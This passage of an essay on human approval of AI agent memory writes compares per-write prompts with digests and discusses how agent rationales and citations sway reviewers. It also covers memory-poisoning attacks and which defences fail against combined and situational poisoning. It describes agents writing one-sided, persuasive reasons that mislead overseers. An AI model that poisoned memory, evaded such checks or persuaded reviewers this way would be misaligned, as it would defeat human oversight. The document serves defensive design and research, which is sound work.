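To study this for memory, developers could use a coding agent on their own projects for four weeks and decide whether to approve each write. The experimenters would plant test entries at random points, some plainly false and others overbroad, like the staging note. The software would discard every planted entry even if the developer approved it, so none could do harm. The experimenters would also need to record how many sound entries each developer rejected, because d′ can't be calculated without that figure.

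Experimenters would randomly assign each developer 5, 20 or 80 writes a day to review. Halfway through, they could change one thing for each developer and see whether the catch rate recovered.

| Change halfway through | Likely cause of the decline if the catch rate recovers |
|---|---|
| A few days without reviews | Fatigue |
| A prompt with a new layout | Habituation |
| A list of the harmful entries the developer missed | Learned trust |
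| A larger share of harmful entries | Rarity |

The causes overlap, so the results wouldn't separate them perfectly. A few days off might reduce habituation too, and a developer who found more harmful entries would also trust the agent less.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether users disagree with an agent less over time and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. In this experiment, the second measure could be how often developers open the source of an entry about permissions compared with an entry about formatting.

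The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the catch rate from c₁ to c₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of harmful entries needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.84 × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] / (c₁ − c₂)²

Detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's test, would require about 103 harmful entries early in the study and the same number late in it. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would require about 384 in each period, or 768 in total. If 2% of writes were harmful, developers would have to review 38,400 writes to encounter that many. A hundred developers each reviewing 20 writes a day could do this in about 19 working days. The study would actually need more writes, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other and because each group in the experiment would need about that many.

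If developers who review 20 writes a day caught a high share of harmful entries in the first week and about the same share in the fourth, per-write approval would be practical for many people who use one agent. If they missed most harmful entries from the first day on, fewer prompts would help little, and designers would have to change what the prompt shows.

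## Single prompts compared with digests

An agent can ask the user to approve each memory write when it is proposed, or it can hold the proposals as staged writes and show them together in a digest, a list the user reviews at the end of a session or day. The user reads about the same amount either way. A digest interrupts less and puts related entries side by side, but it arrives when the user remembers less of the context, delays saving useful notes, and makes it easy to accept everything at once.

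Most of the evidence on choosing between single prompts and digests comes from studies of agent actions, security messages and phone notifications. One study, of a tool called SemanticCommit, used lists of stored notes.

### Plans and permission requests

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Both figures concern agent actions rather than memory writes, but they suggest that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, which would favour digests.

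However, users could reject far more plans without thinking any harder. A plan has many parts, and a user may reject it because of one. Suppose a plan has k parts and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others. The chance of rejecting the plan is then

1 − 0.97ᵏ

With 16 parts, this comes to about 39%. A user who gave each part only as much thought as a permission request would still reject plans at the rate Anthropic reports.

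Plans also differ from permission requests in content and stakes. Most requests are probably for routine commands, whereas a plan can set the direction for hours of work. Users may often reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because it is dangerous, and a plan is easy to change before the work starts. Like any approval rate, the figures also don't measure how often users catch problems.

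Wang and colleagues describe systems in which the user makes one decision about a plan instead of approving each step. A memory digest differs from such a plan because its items may not serve a single goal. It may list six unrelated facts, which the user reads as six small prompts. An agent also can't offer a plan for its memory in advance, because it doesn't know at the start of a session what it will learn.

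Digests may give users more reason to keep reading than single prompts do, because each digest is more likely to contain something to correct. If 2% of writes are harmful, only one prompt in 50 contains a harmful entry, but a digest of 20 entries has a 33% chance of containing at least one.

### Interruptions and wrong answers

Interrupting people with a prompt can make them worse at answering it, as well as at the work it interrupts. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) taught 24 people which permissions a browser extension should never have. Participants had to sort the whole list of permissions correctly before they began accepting or rejecting a series of permission warnings.

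Participants answered 22.9% of the warnings wrongly when they had to keep a seven-digit code in mind, 8.8% when the warning came just after they had recalled the code, and 7.4% when they had no other task. They had all learned the right answers, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. A developer who gets a memory prompt while tracing a bug also has a lot to keep in mind.

Williams similarly found that people were more likely to accept fake update messages that interrupted a demanding memory task than ones that came after it.

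Jenkins and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 856 people, who watched a short video and wrote a summary of it. A message offering to remove unwanted software from their browser appeared at one of nine moments.

| When the message appeared | Share of people who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While they were watching, typing, copying a code or closing the window | 74–87% |
| As they started the first task, after the video or on moving to another site | 44–46% |
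| While they waited for a page to load or a file to process | 22–24% |

The researchers counted any response as attention, even dismissing the message, so these figures don't show whether people chose well. They do suggest that an agent could keep using single prompts but time them better. Developers often wait for a coding agent to finish a task, and a memory prompt could appear then.

Software can't always tell when someone is free, though. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) examined 398 unprompted offers of help from an AI programming assistant. People took up 53% of the offers, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. Offers did best after someone had changed several lines of code, written a comment or run the program. A person who had stopped typing might be thinking, and participants preferred to ask for help themselves at such moments.

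Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days as an assistant offered to help improve their code. Developers took up 52% of the offers made just after a commit, which saves finished work to the project's history. After rejecting an AI edit, they took up 31% of offers and dismissed 62%. The assistant offered different help at the two moments, so timing may not explain the whole gap, and the study measured interest rather than accuracy.

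The result still suggests a problem with immediate memory prompts. When a developer rejects an edit, the agent may have learned a preference worth saving, but asking about it immediately would mean asking when these developers were least receptive.

### How often to send a digest

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 smartphone users in India to receive notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all. The experiment lasted two weeks. People who got three batches a day reported better concentration, less stress and higher productivity than those with normal delivery. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear benefit.

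Batching also had drawbacks. People who received three batches a day worried more about missing important notifications. In *Stress and productivity patterns of interrupted, synergistic, and antagonistic office activities*, Zaman, Wesley and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment in which 63 people answered eight emails while writing a report. Those who scored high on neuroticism found a batch of emails more stressful than emails arriving one by one.

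Together, the two experiments support sending a few digests a day rather than one every hour, and letting users choose the schedule. Neither experiment tested whether people made better decisions about what they received.

### What the user still remembers

An immediate prompt reaches the developer while they still remember the reason for an entry. By the end of the day, the developer in the staging example may have forgotten the typo and see only a plausible sentence about slow tests.

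But right after giving the instruction, the developer is still impatient. Half an hour later, with the typo fix live, the developer might find it easier to consider whether the permission should apply to anyone else. A digest at the end of the session may therefore work better than an immediate prompt or a digest at the end of the day. This is a guess, since none of these experiments varied the delay between an instruction and a decision about storing it.

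A digest can make up for some forgetting by showing the message that led to each entry and what the agent was doing at the time. For the staging note, it would show the developer's instruction to skip the tests next to the corrected typo.

### Finding conflicts in stored notes

A new note can contradict an old one, and a user who sees only the new note can't tell. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that compares new information with a list of stored notes, highlights possible conflicts and explains each one. The user can check for conflicts before anything changes or have the tool propose edits immediately.

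Twelve people used both SemanticCommit and ChatGPT Canvas, which lets a user edit a document by chatting with the model. They worked with two lists of 30 items, one describing a computer game and the other containing an AI adviser's notes about a student's finances. With each tool, they had to fit three new pieces of information into a list without changing anything unrelated.

| Average per task | SemanticCommit | ChatGPT Canvas |
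|---|---|---|
| All edits | 5.83 | 3.5 |
| Edits the person made or requested one at a time | 4 | 0.65 |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |

Six of the 12 participants always checked for conflicts before letting SemanticCommit change anything. People took longer with SemanticCommit, but the researchers found no significant difference in how demanding the two tools felt. Nine people said it gave them more control.

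Canvas failed to find any conflicts in 18 cases, and in nine of them people accepted the result without checking further. People also relied too much on SemanticCommit, with five participants skipping parts of the list that it hadn't highlighted. A digest that marked some entries as doubtful might likewise lead users to skip the rest.

The study was small, and the tools differed in many ways besides conflict checking. Edits, time and people's own ratings don't measure how many conflicts remained in the finished lists. Both tools used models of GPT-4o's generation, and current models would probably miss fewer conflicts. The study didn't compare prompts with digests, but it showed that people will spend time checking a new note against old ones when software points out where to look.

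### Six entries in one digest

Suppose the developer in the staging example receives this digest at the end of the session:

1. The text of the help page is in `help.md`.
2. Staging tests may be skipped when they are slow.
3. The user prefers short commit messages.
4. Product photos must be smaller than 500 KB.
5. Since the test database moved, every staging run takes over an hour.
6. The release script posts a message in the team's chat.

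On its own, the permission to skip slow tests looks like an exception for an unusually bad evening. The note about the test database is true and gives no permission. Together, they could lead an agent to skip the tests before every release, because the tests are now always slow. The developer should reject the permission and keep the note, which might prompt someone to fix the delay.

With single prompts, the developer might approve the permission at six o'clock and the database note at seven. The second prompt would give the developer no reason to reconsider the permission unless it also showed that entry. A single prompt can therefore offer the same comparison as a digest, but only if the software looks for related entries and displays them.

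The developer could miss the connection in the digest too, because two unrelated entries separate the notes. The software could put both notes under the heading "Releases" and add the line "With both entries stored, an agent could skip staging tests before every release."

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement on agent actions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

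Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
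| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

People became somewhat more reluctant to approve any request as the screens showed more information. They also got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The d′ calculated from these rates rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the linked version.

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts, and the benefit of arranging them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the linked version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. A one-line summary might therefore work for two notes about staging tests but fail for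 a pattern spread over five notes.

### When waiting costs nothing

Hermes loads its memory only at the start of a session, so a note approved at two o'clock has no effect on a session that is already running and ends at five. The developer therefore loses nothing by reviewing the note at five, as long as no other session needs it before then.

More generally, let m be the number of sessions that start during the wait and would have used a sound note, g the time the note would have saved in each, and i the time lost to an immediate prompt. Waiting costs less than interrupting when

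m × g < i

For one Hermes session with a review at the end, m is zero. But suppose 10 agents share a memory and together start 80 sessions a day, and one agent proposes a note at midday. About 40 sessions will start before an evening digest. If one in ten of those sessions would have used the note and saved a minute, waiting for the digest loses four minutes, which is probably more time than a single prompt would take.

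An agent may also need a note during the session that produced it. Suppose one agent discovers that the staging server has a new address while nine others are still trying the old one. The others need the new address immediately, so the agent should prompt the developer for approval. The software could instead share the note and delete it at the end of the day unless the developer approves it, but then a harmful note could do damage for several hours before anyone read it.

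A digest at the end of a session can come too late. Nous Research says that a Hermes chat on a messaging platform can run for weeks as one session, and by the end the user would have forgotten why most entries existed. The company advises users to start a new session when they finish a task, change topic or begin a new day. Hermes could show the digest then, just before it reloads its memory.

### Designing a digest

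A digest should be short because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of entries. Comparing every entry with every other means checking n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six entries, 190 for 20 and 435 for 30. Vaithilingam and colleagues chose lists of 30 because finding conflicts by hand was already becoming unwieldy at that length. When they prepared their test lists, carefully checking one new item for conflicts with the others could take 10 minutes.

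A long digest is less of a problem when people can judge each item separately. Specialists reading mammograms found cancers just as well throughout long runs of cases, but they didn't have to compare one woman's images with another's. Memory entries can change each other's meaning, so a limit of six to ten entries per digest seems a sensible starting point, though no experiment here tested that limit.

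Limiting the size of each digest doesn't reduce the total amount of review. An assistant that proposes 20 writes a day would need three or four digests of six writes each, which is close to the schedule that helped people in the notification experiment. Ten agents that together propose 400 writes a day would need 67 digests, or one every seven minutes of an eight-hour day. Entries that don't fit should stay out of active memory until someone reviews them. The software would also have to propose fewer writes or choose which ones people see.

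Grouping entries by subject makes related ones easier to compare. Gemini CLI's inbox instead groups proposals by kind, such as new skills and memory updates, so the two staging notes would appear together only if they were already adjacent. The digest should also include related entries already in memory, because a new entry may conflict with a note the user approved weeks ago.

For a change or deletion, the user needs to see the old text, which Hermes already shows. For example, "Run the staging tests before major releases" looks like a sensible rule on its own, but it is clearly weaker than the entry it would replace, "Run the staging tests before every release".

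The software should also record how much a rejection covers. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users either refuse one action or rule out a whole approach. In a digest, a developer could choose between "don't save this note" and "don't save permissions to skip tests". The second choice would stop the agent from proposing the same permission again in different words. It would also be a standing rule, so the developer should be able to see and change it.

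A digest should not let users accept high-risk entries and the rest with a single button. Someone who clicks through 20 prompts has at least had each entry on the screen, but an "approve all" command, which Hermes offers, can accept entries the user never scrolled to. Removing the command altogether might backfire, because users who get tired of the prompts may turn approval off, which accepts every future entry as well as those in today's digest.

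A compromise would be to let users accept low-risk entries, such as those about formatting, as a group and require a separate decision on each entry that could lead to serious harm. The entries needing separate decisions would include any note that lets an agent skip a check, stop asking for permission, spend money, delete data or share private information. In the six-entry digest, the developer could accept the notes about commit messages and product photos with one click but would have to decide separately whether agents may skip slow staging tests.

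## Whether the agent's own reasons help or mislead the reviewer

The agent usually writes the whole memory request, whether it arrives on its own or in a digest. The request contains the entry, any summary and, in some systems, a rationale, which is the agent's stated reason for storing the entry. A reviewer who reads nothing else sees only the case for storing it.

No published experiment seems to have tested how an agent's reasons affect people's decisions about memory entries. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judged a computer's answers to questions, some with an explanation and some without.

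### What the reason field contains

GitHub Copilot's memories have four fields: subject, fact, citations and reason. In GitHub's example, a version number must match in three places. The agent wrote in the reason field that if the numbers don't match, "the integration can fail or exhibit subtle bugs" and that remembering the locations would help keep them matched.

This reason explains why the fact would be useful, but not how the agent knows it is true. Mismatched versions cause bugs in many projects, so a reviewer could agree with the reason and still have no evidence that these three numbers must match. That evidence is in the cited lines, which Copilot's agents are supposed to open before they use the memory.

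A stated reason may also differ from whatever led the agent to propose the entry. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output, and a useful one helps people achieve their goal. A faithful rationale can still mislead. For example, an agent might accurately report that it proposed the note about staging tests because it wanted to save time, but this would not make the note any less dangerous.

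### Early experiments on explanations

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice an AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people across three tasks. Some people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as a person working alone. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review.

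On the beer reviews, the AI alone scored 84% and people alone scored 82%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. The same effects in memory review would lead people to store more sound entries but also more harmful ones.

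*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button first.

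| When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | – | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three designs that encouraged thinking first | 48% | 27% |

The three designs helped people resist wrong advice, but they did not raise accuracy overall, and people found them more complex. The researchers detected no difference between the three, so the result doesn't show that choosing an answer first works better than waiting. People who said they enjoy demanding thinking benefited most.

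### Explanations written by language models

Language models write more fluent explanations than those earlier systems did. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight hard factual questions each. A fictional AI assistant got half of the questions wrong. Each of its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

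In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but rarely solve the problem themselves. Each group of 25 people judged answers from a model that was right half the time.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
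|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning steps | 75.0% | 54.0% |

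In both experiments, a one-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 to 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about four or five. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. Their figures suggest that the explanations did inform people somewhat, because acceptance rose more for correct answers than for wrong ones. For a memory gate, however, the increase in accepted wrong answers is the greater concern.

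Suppose memory reviewers reacted in the same way, and 20 of 1,000 proposed entries were harmful. If each entry came with a one-sided rationale, reviewers would approve about one more harmful entry and about 133 more sound ones than if they saw the entries alone. If arguments for and against replaced that rationale, reviewers would reject about two more harmful entries and about 62 more sound ones. The replacement would be worthwhile if one harmful entry did more damage than the loss of 28 sound ones. This is likely for notes that allow untested checkout releases and unlikely for notes about commit messages.

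These numbers only illustrate the trade-off. Each of Palod's groups judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance could explain the difference between 58.0% and 46.9%. People reviewing an agent's memory may also know much more about their own projects than Palod's participants knew about exam physics.

Explanations can also help people both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people LSAT questions and an AI that was right on 60% of them. Explanations from ChatGPT-5 raised agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, people with these explanations found the right answer themselves 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. They scored 72.5% overall, well above the AI's 60%.

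The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. The 27 participants scored 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then made them more confident, but their score stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

Explanations helped more on logic questions, perhaps because a reader can check them against the question, which contains every relevant fact. An agent's reason for saving a memory is often harder to check. If an agent writes "the user prefers fast releases", the reviewer needs to see what the user typed.

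People's ratings are a poor guide to which rationales work. Palod's participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the actual reasoning steps. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

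### When an entry makes no sense without a reason

Leaving out rationales would create a different problem, because the reviewer couldn't tell from an entry alone why the agent proposed it. Suppose the entry is "Do not upgrade the payment library". The new version may have a bug, or the agent may have misread an error message or followed bad advice on a web page. If the agent added "Refunds failed in tonight's tests after the upgrade to version 5", the reviewer could check the test results. Zhong and colleagues found the same problem in some prompts about agent actions.

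A rationale can also expose a mistake. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

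However, this protection depends on the model writing badly. A model that wrote better would leave out the population figures or choose ones that fit, and the answer would still be wrong. A rationale that names something the reviewer can check, such as a failed test, is safer than one that only describes a benefit.

### Evidence that the citations leave out

One possible solution is to ask the agent to cite its evidence. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tested how well citations support memory entries, using 400 unedited entries that language models had written from two collections of long conversations. For each entry, they compared the passages the model had cited with a wider selection that included up to 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation.

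| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that their citations did not fully support | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that the wider history did support | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All entries supported after the wider search | 79.5% | 77.0% |

After the wider search, 313 entries had full support, 78 did not, and nine remained unresolved. The citations alone supported only 201 of the 313, so a reviewer who rejected every entry with insufficient citations would have discarded the other 112, more than a third of the supported entries.

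Liu and Zhao then had three language models decide which entries to store, each using three methods of checking. Depending on the model and method, these checks kept 59% to 90% of the unsupported entries and discarded 3% to 16% of the supported ones. The method that kept the fewest unsupported entries stored 46 of the 78 and discarded about 19 of the 313 supported ones.

Seeing more of the history helped all three models keep supported entries whose citations were incomplete. It didn't reliably help them reject unsupported entries, and two of the models accepted more of those. Models supplied most of the labels treated as correct, although people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of those they checked. No person made the storage decisions, so a human reviewer might do better or worse.

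Many unsupported entries are hard to reject because each part looks right. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy, and a separate passage described her friends and contacts as supportive. The stored entry described her as already building the academy with their support. Both halves have a source, but she hadn't started, and nobody had mentioned support for that plan.

In a controlled test, the models accepted 65% to 88% of such false combinations when shown passages that made each part plausible, but at most 10% when shown irrelevant passages instead. The related passages made the false claims more convincing without proving them. People may make a similar mistake, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

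More thorough checking also caused errors. When the researchers asked the models to confirm four extra details, all of them true, one model's acceptance of supported entries fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, while another's barely changed. A long list of facts to verify could therefore make an automatic reviewer much stricter without making it better at finding errors.

### Three versions of the staging request

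The developer in the staging example could receive the same proposed entry in three forms.

| Version | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Bare entry | "Staging tests may be skipped when they are slow." |
| Persuasive reason | The same entry, followed by: "Staging tests can add an hour to a release. Remembering this preference will get small fixes out quickly and save the user from repeated questions." |
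| User's words and scope | The same entry, followed by: "On 3 March the user wrote: 'The staging tests are really slow. Skip them and release it.' That release corrected one typo on the help page. This entry would apply to every release by anyone on the team." |

The bare entry shows that the permission has no limits, but not that the developer meant it for one release. The developer may remember that, but a manager who reviews the entry later cannot learn it from the prompt.

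The persuasive reason contains nothing obviously false, since the tests are slow and the note would save time. But the agent calls a single instruction a "preference" and leaves out what could go wrong. A very careful reader might notice that the reason is about small fixes while the entry covers every release. Most would probably learn only why storing the note is convenient.

In the third version, the developer asked to release "it", meaning a corrected typo. The manager, who wasn't there, can now see that this request was narrower than a rule for the whole team. Neither the manager nor the developer has to trust the agent's account of what the developer wanted.

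The user's original words can reveal an unjustified inference even when the memory entry sounds close to them. Dash and colleagues found that on average 84% of ChatGPT's memory entries shared wording with something the user had typed. But ChatGPT recorded one user's request, "Give me bands like Nirvana", as "User likes Nirvana", when the user might have been choosing a present for a friend.

### Checking the agent's case

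Quoting the source has the best support of the possible remedies. In Kim's experiment, sources without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding an explanation raised it to 76.9%, so an approval prompt should show the source before the agent's explanation, or perhaps instead of it.

The quotation should also appear on the screen, because many people don't open links. In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. People who click may already be more careful, so clicking may not have caused the difference.

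Software should choose and copy the quotation, since an agent could select only the passages that support its entry. For a permission, the software could always show the user's full message and the task it concerned, then let the reviewer search the rest of the session. Keeping the quotation with the stored entry would also help later. In Liu and Zhao's tests, 8.4% of one model's memories initially altered the time of an event, and this rose to 69.7% after four rounds of rewriting.

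A second model could read the session without seeing the agent's rationale, then write a summary with one argument for storing the entry and one against it. The results from Palod and colleagues offer some support for this, although the second model could also misread the session. Showing the case for an alternative answer only when the AI is unsure would mean less reading, but Bansal's team tried this and found no significant improvement.

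The summary could also come from a log. Hossain and colleagues built such a summary for agent actions, using recorded events and not the agent's own description of them. It described each action's effect and left the reviewer to judge whether the action was a violation. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it completely would have missed the rest. People rated the fuller screens as considerably more work than a short description.

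Asking for a judgment before showing the rationale is harder for memory than for meals, because the agent's proposal implies that the entry is worth storing even when the reason is hidden. The software could instead show the developer's original message and ask "Should this apply to later releases?" before it reveals the draft. A developer who answers "no" would then see that the draft contradicts that answer.

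The extra step would be too slow for every entry, so it makes sense only for entries that could do serious harm.

The prompt could also describe what would change if the user refused the entry. For the staging note, it might read: "If you refuse, agents will run the tests or ask before skipping them. If you accept, they may skip them before any release." The user could then easily weigh the occasional question that would follow a refusal against the risk of an untested checkout release. For the payment library, refusing a correct note might lead another agent to repeat the failed upgrade.

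None of these experiments tested such a statement, and an agent could exaggerate the harm of refusing the note just as it could exaggerate the benefit of storing it. Fixed wording for each type of entry would reduce that risk. For example, every proposed permission could include the line "Without this entry, the agent must still ask", provided the software makes the agent ask.

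## What can be detected at writing, at retrieval and in a later audit

Showing reviewers the user's own words helps only if an entry already has a visible problem. Some entries are harmless when the agent writes them and cause damage only when combined with another entry or used in a situation nobody anticipated. A check at retrieval or in a later audit might catch these, though it would have drawbacks of its own. Most of the evidence here concerns memory entries rather than agent actions, but it comes mainly from tests of software rather than of human reviewers.

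### Three kinds of harm

Suppose a couple use an AI assistant that controls an automatic cat feeder and remembers what they tell it.

*Single-entry harm* is visible in the entry itself. If the assistant proposes to store "feed the cat every 20 minutes", anyone who reads it can tell that something is wrong.

*Combined harm* appears only when entries are used together. One partner asks the assistant to give the cat breakfast at 7:00, and the other, in a separate chat, asks for 7:30. Each entry is sensible on its own, but an assistant that follows both feeds the cat twice.

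*Situational harm* depends on later events. "Feed the cat at 7:00 every morning" is a good entry until the morning the cat needs an empty stomach for an operation. If the operation hadn't been booked when the assistant proposed the entry, even a perfect reviewer would have approved it.

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake by a web agent that learns to edit the first row after filtering a table. This works until a table is sorted differently, and then the agent edits the wrong row.

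The note about staging tests involves all three kinds of harm. A careful reader could notice that its wording is too broad. It is more dangerous alongside the note that every staging run now takes over an hour. It had no effect until a colleague wanted to release a change to the checkout code.

### How well people judge a single entry

Harm in a single entry can still be hard to see, because the reader may need facts that the entry leaves out. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, altered a few details in ordinary memory entries so that the entries would do more damage but still look plausible. For example, an entry might wrongly state that a customer's refunds need no approval. They showed people 240 altered and 240 unaltered entries without saying which were which. At least three people looked at each entry on its own and decided whether the agent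 should keep it.

The reviewers rejected 19.6% of the harmful entries and 11.3% of the sound ones. Their d′, a measure of how well people tell harmful items from sound ones, was about 0.35, compared with about 1.8 for the people in Yan's experiment who had to approve or reject each agent action. If 20 of 1,000 proposed writes were harmful, reviewers like these would reject about four of the harmful writes and about 111 of the sound ones.

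These reviewers had no personal knowledge of what the entries described. A customer-service manager would probably know whether the customer was exempt, but a developer who reads a planted note about an unfamiliar software package knows little more than these reviewers did. Honest mistakes may be easier to spot than entries designed to look plausible.

Software also has trouble detecting attempts to plant false memories. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested four automatic detectors on text written for this purpose. The best detector flagged 84% of the texts with obvious signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work. Retraining another detector on such attacks almost closed the gap between the two types, but the detector then caught fewer than half of either.

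### MemPoison's three levels

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested defences against each kind of harm. They wrote 1,227 cases, checked them by hand and ran them on ten language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each case, an agent stores misleading information and later receives a task to which that information is relevant.

The cases have three levels of difficulty, which roughly match the three kinds of harm. At the first level, one entry is openly false. At the second, several entries look reasonable individually but together mislead the agent. At the third, an entry has no effect until a particular situation arises. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent later did what the attacker wanted, averaged across the models.

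| Defence | Single-entry harm | Combined harm | Situational harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges each entry at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Consistency check, source weighting and unusual-entry filter together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

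The consistency check prevented 89% of the single-entry harm, 56% of the combined harm and 64% of the situational harm. Source weighting at retrieval hardly affected single-entry or situational harm, but it was the best single defence against combined harm. Combined harm often requires the agent to retrieve several entries at once, so keeping one of them out can prevent it.

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks at writing have a structural blind spot. Their figures suggest a weakness rather than a blind spot, since the consistency check still prevented more than half of the combined and situational harm. One reason may be that some situational entries look odd from the start. Their examples include a standing instruction to copy a particular address into every month-end financial report. It has no effect until the end of the month, but someone who read it earlier might ask whose address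 it was, whereas an entry about the cat's feeding time would not raise such a question.

The last row of the table shows how well the defences work together. If the three failed independently, together they would let through about 4% of single-entry cases, 3% of combined cases and 18% of situational cases. The actual figures were 3.9%, 11.6% and 14.2%. The defences seem to have stopped many of the same combined cases, so using them together helped less there than their separate results suggest.

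All of these defences are automatic, so the percentages don't predict how well people would do. A person may recognise a wrong address that software would accept, or may be too tired to read the entry. But missing information limits people too. Even an attentive reviewer can't notice a conflict with an entry that isn't on the screen, although a digest that shows related entries together can help. Reviewers also can't take account of an operation that nobody has booked yet.

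A reviewer can still limit situational harm by narrowing an entry. For example, the entry "Feed the cat at 7:00 unless the vet has said otherwise" would have covered the operation. This works for exceptions the reviewer can imagine, but a list of every possible exception would be too long to be useful.

### Why checking the text gives no guarantee

When the agent retrieves an entry, software can compare it with the current task. Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that a check at this point still can't guarantee safety if it relies only on the entry's text.

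Sharma considers a filter f(m, q) that admits or blocks an entry m based only on the entry and the current question q, and always gives the same answer for the same pair. Sharma assumes that for any question, someone could write fluent text that the memory search would treat as relevant, and that the attacker can try as many versions as necessary. Sharma concludes that the attacker can always find a false entry that the filter admits, so nobody can guarantee that the filter will keep harm below any limit.

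Suppose an agent answers questions about company policy, and its memory contains "The expense limit is now $50,000". The finance director may have said so, or an employee may have made it up to get a claim approved. The words are the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the text must admit both or block both.

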